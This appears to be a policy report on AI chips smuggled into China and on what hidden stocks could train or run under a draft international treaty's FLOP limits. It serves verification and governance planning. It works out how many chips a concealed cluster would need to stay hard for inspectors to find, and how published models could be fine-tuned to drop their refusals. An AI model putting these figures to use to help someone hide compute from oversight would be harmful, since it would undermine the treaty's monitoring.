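In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts covering export-control violations, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

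Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports two figures from the indictment. A Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million of them in a few weeks of spring 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the company's orders went on to China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half did. If only the $510 million of servers reached China, the simplified total above would fall from 608,000 to 360,000 H100e.

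The table sets out how far the courts have tested each part of Epoch AI's list.

| Case | Alleged H100e | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 141,000 | One guilty plea, one defendant denies the charges, one is a fugitive |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | Under investigation in the United States and Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China |
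| Nine others | about 26,500 | Largely unproven when Epoch AI compiled the list in April 2026 |

Prosecutors have since brought more cases. In October 2026 they charged the owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, that is about 17,000 H100e. These charges are also unproven.

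### Customs records and newer claims

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in servers, so it does not depend on court cases or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain this gap if traders hid the exports from Malaysian officials but declared the servers to Chinese ones.

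The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro case. Smuggled servers often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so if the Chinese records use resale prices, the figure falls to between 90,000 and 120,000. Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ for reasons other than smuggling, for instance when goods only pass through a port. Some of the servers may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment, so adding this figure to Epoch AI's total could count them twice. But if smuggling explains most of the gap, ChinaTalk's low estimate of 194,000 H100e for all routes looks implausible, given how many chips this one route carried.

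Searching trade records for named products finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian data. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and it says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

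Border seizures are also small. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October, after 72 in June. If each held eight chips, as is common, that is about 800 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025. This fits Epoch AI's view that investigators are much more likely to discover a smuggling scheme afterwards than to stop the shipments.

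A much larger allegation appeared in November 2026, when the technology news outlet The Information reported that a network of companies had helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The report linked Megaspeed to the network, and Reuters could not verify the allegations, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) adds that the network supplied either chips or remote access to them, and that the account did not establish how much hardware physically reached China.

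Suppose all 240,000 chips arrived by the end of 2025 and none were already on Epoch AI's list. They would add at most 240,000 H100e to the known cases, and the simplified calculation would give a total of about 1.4 million if the detection rate stayed the same. But an analyst who thought three-quarters of smuggling was still undetected should have expected large new cases to surface, so the allegation is equally compatible with a total of 660,000 and a detection rate of about 52%. It does make the bottom of Epoch AI's range hard to defend, since the known cases alone would come to about 344,000 H100e after the allowance for false reports.

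Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having earlier sworn that there was no evidence of smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

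Huang said the diversion happened several sales after Nvidia's own, and he denied that the company had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though its investigation was continuing. His admission is stronger evidence because it goes against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't indicate how many chips were smuggled. If Nvidia does lose track of chips once its first customer resells them, its records alone can't provide that number.

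### Evidence that would narrow the range

Even 290,000 H100e would be enough for 290 hidden clusters of 1,000 H100s, so a better estimate cannot remove the limit that smuggled chips set on new controls. Inspectors would still need a better estimate, because they could not tell whether they had found most of the smuggled chips without knowing roughly how many there are.

The most useful evidence would be a direct measurement of the detection rate. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. Serial numbers could serve as the marks for chips. If investigators obtained the serial numbers of 100 smuggled chips found in China and 25 of them matched chips from known cases, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 34%. With the other assumptions held fixed, the total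 would then be between about 450,000 and 890,000 H100e, a far narrower range than the present one.

This would work only if server makers shared their records and the sample were reasonably representative. Chips on open sale are the easiest to find, but chips that end users imported through their own shell companies might never be put on sale. Smugglers may also have tampered with the numbers.

Settling the Megaspeed case would also help narrow the estimate. In the simplified calculation, the total is about 430,000 H100e if none of the company's missing chips reached China and about 780,000 if all of them did. Part of that difference comes from the method, which assumes three undetected chips for every chip in a known case. Court records could settle the quantities in the Supermicro case, including how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

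Juniewicz's comparison could be repeated for other countries on the smuggling routes, although it works only where Chinese importers declare what they bring in.

To give the US government better data, CNAS proposed requiring sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. It also proposed that intelligence agencies make chip smuggling a higher priority, and that the government reward whistleblowers. The rewards would be modelled on a programme for securities fraud that has helped US regulators collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Insiders are likely to know how many chips a scheme moved, which outsiders can only estimate.

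BIS may lack the staff to use much of this. CNAS calculated that three reported smuggling cases likely made about $140 million in profit, more than double BIS's annual export enforcement budget of $55 million.

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not predict what happened next, because the United States has since loosened its controls, at least on paper, and investigators have disrupted several large operations. Either change could have reduced smuggling. It is also uncertain how many of the smuggled chips still work. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can repair them.

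## Working out what a stock of chips can train or run

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e. One developer with all of them could repeat the largest known training run in about nine days. If they were split evenly among 41,250 owners, each would have 16 H100e and would need about a thousand years. To judge how dangerous a hidden stock is, inspectors therefore need to know how many chips each owner can connect, as well as the total.

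### Calculating the training time

The length of a training run depends on its total FLOP, the number of chips and the useful speed of each chip:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)

Chips always work below the maximum speed on their data sheets, because they spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a developer achieves.

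Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so at 50% utilisation it would perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A thousand H100s would then perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training ceiling in the draft treaty, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. In 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would take 23 days. The draft treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't stay under the ceiling by switching to less precise numbers.

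The table applies the same calculation to stocks of different sizes.

| Chips, H100e | 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty's ceiling) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Kimi K2.5, January 2026) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000, pooled | 25 minutes | 2.4 hours | 9 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 days | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 67 days | 16 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 years | 1,000 years |

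Time is inversely proportional to utilisation, so every figure in the table doubles if utilisation falls from 50% to 25%.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although its estimate of the FLOP used is speculative. Newer models may well have used more. Epoch AI finds that the FLOP used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a leading run in mid-2026 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The times in the last column would then be five times as long, at 44 days for the pooled chips and 79 years for the thousand chips.

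Developers do not need a run of that size to build a capable model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Grok 4 scored 147 with about 86 times as much training compute. Errors in the FLOP estimates may explain part of that gap, and Kimi K2.5 also benefited from six more months of improvements in methods and data. Even so, an owner of 1,000 chips with Moonshot's methods and data could have trained a model about as good as Grok 4 in a little over two months.

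### Real runs on weaker chips

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower links than the H100. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 30% of the speed assumed in the table. The formula would have predicted 17 days.

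At DeepSeek's pace, 1,000 chips would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slower than the table suggests but still easily practical. DeepSeek's chip-hour total also excludes the experiments it ran beforehand, and a developer working in secret would need to run experiments too.

The 50% assumption is probably close to the best a developer could achieve. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which H100s reached 70–75% of their maximum 16-bit speed on plain matrix multiplication. A complete training run can't sustain that rate because it includes a lot of other work.

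Older chips can still complete the run, but they take longer. An A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A thousand of them running at half that speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 74 days. China legally imported roughly 198,000 A100s, enough for many clusters of that size if the chips still work.

Chinese developers have also trained models without any Nvidia chips, though seldom. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. The company followed it a year later with Spark X1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering).

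Huawei has trained models on its own Ascend chips too, but the runs it has disclosed used only several thousand chips. Four thousand Ascend 910Bs running at half their 16-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. They would probably take longer in practice, since developers describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. In 2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

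### Why the draft treaty stops at 10²⁴ FLOP

Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty sets two lower limits:

- It would ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that already existed when the agreement took effect.
- It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Smaller runs would need no permission.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement sets its limits in FLOP. The paper says it would be better to limit what a model can do, but developers learn that only after training it, when it may be too late. Developers can calculate FLOP before training, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

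Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous system. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text. These formulas don't predict what the model will be able to do, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The drafters compare the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. They therefore set the ceiling slightly below the training compute of models such as DeepSeek-V3, which they believe aren't yet dangerous.

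The drafters also left some margin because they expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then improved algorithms would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a better model. They set the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it, and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless.

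One objection is that the ceiling is too low. Grok 4 used 500 times as much training compute as the ceiling allows without causing a catastrophe, and the treaty would prevent people from building useful models above the ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". But Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with less than six times the FLOP that the ceiling allows, which weakens the objection because it suggests that the ceiling is much closer to the frontier in capability than the factor of 500 implies.

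The same comparison supports the opposite worry, that the ceiling is too high. The drafters admit they would be gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty began. If someone found a method that needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, a single H100 could complete the run in 28 hours, and no limit on cluster size would prevent it. The draft's limits on AI research are meant to keep such a method from being found.

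### Pooled chips and scattered chips

The table's 25-minute figure applies only if one developer has all 660,000 H100e, connects them with fast links and keeps them busy. The smuggled stock probably falls far short of these conditions, since dozens of separate dealers handled most of it. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025.

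Chinese-made chips are similarly scattered. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's Ascend chips could together perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, 20 times what training Grok 4 took. But they doubt that this is enough to create a leading model, because dozens of developers share the chips, inference takes up a large part of the chips' time, and large Huawei clusters have had poor utilisation.

Scattered chips would also be poorly connected. An H100 can send data to others in the same server at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 over PCIe 4.0, a common general-purpose connection. Chips in different buildings usually have much slower links. Developers can train across distant sites, but somewhat less efficiently. The draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second. It uses that figure because internet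 connections outside data centres are slower.

The formula does not account for memory, which also limits what the chips can train. During training, they must hold the model's weights, the next adjustments to those weights, and records of earlier adjustments. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little to train the largest open-weight models no matter how long the owner is willing to wait.

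The pooled stock would also need a site almost as large as Amazon's in New Carlisle, with about one gigawatt of power capacity and $33 billion in capital costs, and nobody could hide a site that size from satellites for long.

The pooled figure still has some use despite these limits. A government could order the owners on its territory to hand over their chips, and it could build the site openly if it had decided to leave the agreement. The nine days would then be the computing part of its breakout time, and building the site would probably take much longer.

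A few smuggled shipments may also have been large enough to matter without pooling. If the roughly 111,000 H100e that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres had all gone to one developer with a suitable site, that developer could repeat Grok 4's training in 52 days. Nobody has shown that this happened.

Inspectors can turn the formula around to find which clusters they most need to look for. The number of chips needed is the total FLOP divided by the time available and the useful speed. A developer prepared to wait 100 days would need these numbers of H100s at the speed assumed in the table:

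- about 116 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP;
- about 670 for one the size of Kimi K2.5's;
- about 58,000 for one the size of Grok 4's.

At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 116 H100s would cost about $3.6 million, which a wealthy individual could pay. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a data centre of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A developer could therefore plausibly hide enough chips to exceed the draft treaty's ceiling, but would struggle to hide enough for a run the size of Grok 4's.

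How serious this failure is depends on how much of the danger comes from the most powerful models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose security hardware that would let chips prove how their owners had used them. They expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think this would probably not prevent a regime from governing the most powerful models, which they regard as the most likely source of international security risks.

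Their argument is sound for a regime aimed at frontier models, since an owner of 1,000 chips would need 16 years to repeat even a run from 2025. Epoch AI projects from published models that about 30 models it counts as notable will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and the same owner would need three years for each. The argument is weaker for a regime aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to help design a pathogen, because algorithmic progress brings that level closer to the reach of a small hidden cluster every year.

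### Running published models

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without training anything. The number of chips they need depends mainly on memory, because the chips must hold all of the model's weights.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 2026 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) but uses 49 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word, according to NVIDIA. DeepSeek divided most of the model into small sections called experts, and a part called the router picks a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, explains that all the experts have to be ready on the chips because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

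V4-Pro's weights take up about 960 gigabytes in the compressed form that DeepSeek published, and the model runs on one server with eight H200s, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide for users of an open-source program that runs language models. An H100 has less memory than an H200, so an owner would need at least 12 H100s to hold the weights, and in practice probably two servers of eight. Either set of chips falls within the draft treaty's allowance for unmonitored clusters, so an owner could run V4-Pro without declaring the chips.

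Scattered ownership hardly matters for running a model, because separate copies don't need to exchange results. At 16 H100e per copy, the 660,000 smuggled H100e could run about 41,000 copies of V4-Pro. The low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100e, could run about 18,000. These figures are rough because the smuggled chips vary in memory.

Each copy of a model can serve many users at once. On a server with eight AMD MI355X chips, vLLM's developers tested settings that allow up to 128 requests at a time. A thousand such chips would fill 125 servers, which could handle up to 16,000 requests at once.

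Old chips run new models more slowly and use more electricity. NVIDIA claims that one of its Blackwell systems delivers 30 times as much V4-Pro output per watt as H200s at a similar response speed. NVIDIA has an interest in selling the newer system, but even if the figure is right, the gain would matter more to a company with millions of customers than to someone running a few copies for a prohibited purpose.

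Better models can also make old chips more productive. According to NVIDIA, V4-Pro needs 73% fewer FLOP per token than DeepSeek's V3.2 of December 2025, so the same amount of computation yields almost four times as many tokens. The makers of an open-weight model can therefore increase the output of a hidden stock of chips without ever dealing with its owners.

Published weights thus set a floor that depends on how good the best open-weight model is. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, which only their developers can run, by an average of four months since January 2026.

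Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and on longer simulated attacks, about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models.

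CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* series that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The three assessments roughly agree, though they use different tests.

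Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about six months, anyone with a server or two will soon be able to run a model that strong.

The draft treaty would not prevent this. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their framework focuses on training, but they warn that governments will also have to control inference, by more invasive means, if a model exists whose use alone could cause a catastrophe. They say the same of a model that can automate much of AI research, since its owners could use it to find algorithms that make up for their lack of chips.

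In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this. Open-weight models have improved considerably since then, so the judgement needs revisiting before anyone relies on it.

More chips may also make a model more capable without further training, because a developer can let it work longer on each problem or try many answers and keep the best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists this among the weaknesses of training thresholds, because researchers understand the effect much less well than that of training. The number of copies the chips can run could therefore understate what an owner of several thousand chips can do.

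### Adapting published models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, for example to teach it a specialised skill or stop it refusing dangerous requests. It takes far fewer FLOP than training from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, or roughly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for V4-Pro. A run of 10²² FLOP, the most that the draft treaty allows without monitoring, could cover about 34 billion tokens. Sixteen H100s would complete it in a week if the model fitted in their memory.

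Memory is a tighter limit than FLOP for owners with few chips. Spheron says that full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, takes about four times as much memory as running the model. LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, takes about 50% more memory than running the model. The table applies these ratios to the two sizes of DeepSeek V4 and gives the smallest number of H100s that would have enough memory.

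| Use | V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 170 GB, 3 H100s | 960 GB, 12 H100s |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 255 GB, 4 H100s | 1,440 GB, 18 H100s |
| Full fine-tuning | 680 GB, 9 H100s | 3,840 GB, 48 H100s |

These figures are minimums. Spheron's ratios are general, and full fine-tuning usually needs less compressed weights, which would take more memory than the table shows.

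An owner who stayed within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s could thus adapt V4-Flash but would have slightly too little memory for even the less demanding kind of fine-tuning on V4-Pro. Buying H200s instead would not help, because the draft limits memory as well as speed. Nine H200s have just under the limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

The drafters set a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many had published the weights. They argue that governments can prevent large modifications to these models even though they can't stop people from using them. That is true of monitored data centres, but an owner of 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²³ FLOP in 28 hours and would have more than enough memory for V4-Pro.

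## Projecting how fast existing chips become obsolete

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could train a capable model in about two months in 2026. Its capability in 2031 depends on how its chips age. People call an AI chip obsolete when it breaks down, when its maker stops supporting it, when it costs more to run than it earns, or when newer chips reduce it to a tiny part of the world's computing power. Only breakdowns are certain to shrink the uncontrolled stock. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress lets the surviving chips do more every year.

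### Breakdowns

Commentators often claim that a busy AI chip lasts three years at most. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, attributes the claim to an unnamed Google architect, who estimated that chips at 60–70% utilisation last one to two years, or three at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post. The post seems to show an interview from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour, which rewards confident answers. Goedecke suspects that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would simply have given it.

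Another common figure is a failure rate of 9% a year. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* credits it to a Meta study, but others extrapolated it from Meta's data. TrendForce, a market research firm, sets out the calculation. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips or faulty links between them interrupted the run 148 times, and faulty memory interrupted it 72 times. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or 9% over a year at the same rate.

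The calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip, although restarting the job clears many faults. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering quickly from such faults, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 chips. If those shares applied to Meta's run, the 9% would drop to between 2% and 7%, and some of the remaining chips would still be repairable.

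The same method gives a lower rate, about 3% per chip each year, for a more recent job on about 32,000 chips, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, each with eight chips, and about 31% of the interruptions came from the chips' memory or computing circuits. However, the operators had become quicker at isolating malfunctioning chips, which reduces interruptions without making any chip last longer.

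Supercomputers provide longer records. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 chip-years of operation on a US government machine with 18,688 Nvidia chips, and found that survival depended on how well the machine removed heat. Goedecke reads its curves for the best-cooled part of the machine as showing that over 95% of chips survived three years. Over 90% of the chips closest to the cold air survived six years, as did over 60% of those furthest from it.

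Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, bought 128 used V100s that data centres had thrown out and ran AI models on them for a year. Nvidia released the V100 in 2018. One of the 128 chips failed, a rate of 0.8%, though with so few chips the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. The failure rate they report, 6.25%, also counts five ordinary processors and two network cards. They had stress-tested the chips and discarded the weak ones before starting.

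| Cluster | What the count includes | Yearly rate per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s training Llama 3 | Interruptions caused by a chip, its links or its memory | 9% |
| About 32,000 chips, 2026 paper | Interruptions caused by a chip's memory or circuits | 3% |
| Titan, best-cooled part | Chips that failed over six years | 2–8% |
| 128 second-hand V100s | Chips that died in one year | 0.8% |

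A yearly survival rate of 90% is near the pessimistic end of the evidence for chips with decent cooling. Operators also report long chip lives, though they have an interest in doing so. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server.

Newer chips may break more often. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, possibly because they have more memory (96 gigabytes against 40 in the chips compared). Memory was also the largest single cause of interruptions in the 32,000-chip job. By contrast, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. But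 its main results concern A100s and the related A40s, and Delta's H100s stood idle most of the time. Blackwells, which Epoch AI thinks made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, are too new for anyone to know how they fare after five years.

Faults can slow a hidden project even when no chip fails permanently. On Delta, one error put a server out of action for 23 hours. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that Meta spent 56% of the training time of an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures. The 32,000-chip job lost only 3–5% of its time to all causes, including failures. A secret operator with a small staff might lose a share of time closer to Meta's on OPT-175B, so its training runs could take twice as long as expected from its chip count.

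### Repairs, drivers and spare parts

Manufacturers and their partners repair much of the hardware counted in these survival rates. Titan's chips went through three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. *ReviveMoE* also cites IBM, which found that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. At those rates, an operator would lose between 21% and 46% of its hardware in a year if every failure were permanent.

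That is a rough upper limit for the owner of a smuggled cluster, which Nvidia would not service. Cao and colleagues' experience suggests that the real loss would be much smaller. Without vendor support, they fixed 50 of their 58 incidents by resetting a connection or restarting software. Seven of the eight parts that failed for good were ordinary processors and network cards, which anyone can buy second-hand. The team also kept 10% more chips than it needed. But one small cluster of a simple, older design is weak evidence about thousands of H100s, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an owner without support must learn to diagnose and repair hardware or replace more of it.

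Chip makers update their drivers, the programs through which computers control the chips, to fix security holes and keep the drivers compatible with new AI software. When a maker ends this support, the last version keeps working. A cloud company that runs strangers' programs can't safely leave security holes unpatched, but the owner of a hidden cluster can keep it off the internet. Manufacturers could also withhold updates to press owners into complying with a regime, but that wouldn't happen merely because a chip is old.

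An owner who gets no software updates loses future improvements in speed. Fortune (2025) quotes a note by the investment research firm Alpine Macro saying that software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally. The owner of an unsupported A100 keeps that gain but must make any further gains without Nvidia's help.

Cao and colleagues wrote their own program for running language models on V100s. It splits a model across a chain of up to 80 chips, with as little as one layer on each, and passes the results from chip to chip. This requires little data to move between chips, which suits the V100's slow links.

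Their results show that a chip's speed on paper can greatly overstate its usefulness. A cluster of 128 V100s has the same rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 16.2 H100s. Running a language model with 8 billion parameters, the cluster did the work of about eight H100s. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it produced only a thirteenth as much text as a server with eight H100s, because each V100 has just 16 gigabytes of memory. Old chips therefore lose practical value as models get bigger, even if they keep working.

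### Rents, resale prices and depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, recording part of it each year as depreciation. A longer schedule lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. Amazon lengthened its schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Meta moved to 5.5 years for most of its servers in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion, according to company accounts cited in Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026). The largest cloud companies now use roughly six years, according to Barchart's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*.

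Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, criticized these schedules in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia replaces its products every two to three years, so its customers should not lengthen the accounting lives of the chips they buy. He estimated that these customers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers use its chips for four to six years.

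Rental prices have since supported Nvidia's side. A Russian article, *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals with smaller cloud companies averaged $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In early November, customers of Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, paid $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $1.49 for an A100, a chip then six years old.

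Owners also expect to keep renting out old chips for years. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026).

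A temporary shortage of computing power explains much of this. Late in November, Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported cuts of up to 35%. Burry's three-year period has also barely begun, so the 2026 rents don't settle the dispute, but they do show that few owners had a financial reason to scrap an H100 that year.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes how a chip's value approaches zero once electricity and cooling cost more than the chip earns. An H100 uses 700 watts, and doubling that to include the rest of the server and the cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour. An H100's rent would have to fall by about 95% from its October level before it no longer covered the electricity.

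Princeton's argument is more convincing for data centres that can't get more power. Their owners earn more by using the available electricity for newer chips, which do more work per watt, and may retire old chips that are still profitable. But Tom's Hardware notes that many older buildings supply about 20 kilowatts to each rack (a cabinet of servers), while a rack of Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Owners would have to rebuild these sites to use such systems, and until then A100s are the best use of the space.

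When chips lose value, they become easier for a prohibited project to buy. Cao and colleagues found that by March 2026, second-hand prices had fallen from $12,000 at launch to $1,900 for the 40-gigabyte A100, and from $10,000 to $60 for the V100. A thousand of these A100s would have cost $1.9 million, not including servers and cables, and could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 74 days at half speed.

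Cao and colleagues calculate that someone could build their cluster of 128 V100 chips for $22,000 in March 2026. On paper, it slightly exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster would be poor for training a large model, but sellers of $60 chips are unlikely to ask buyers how they plan to use them.

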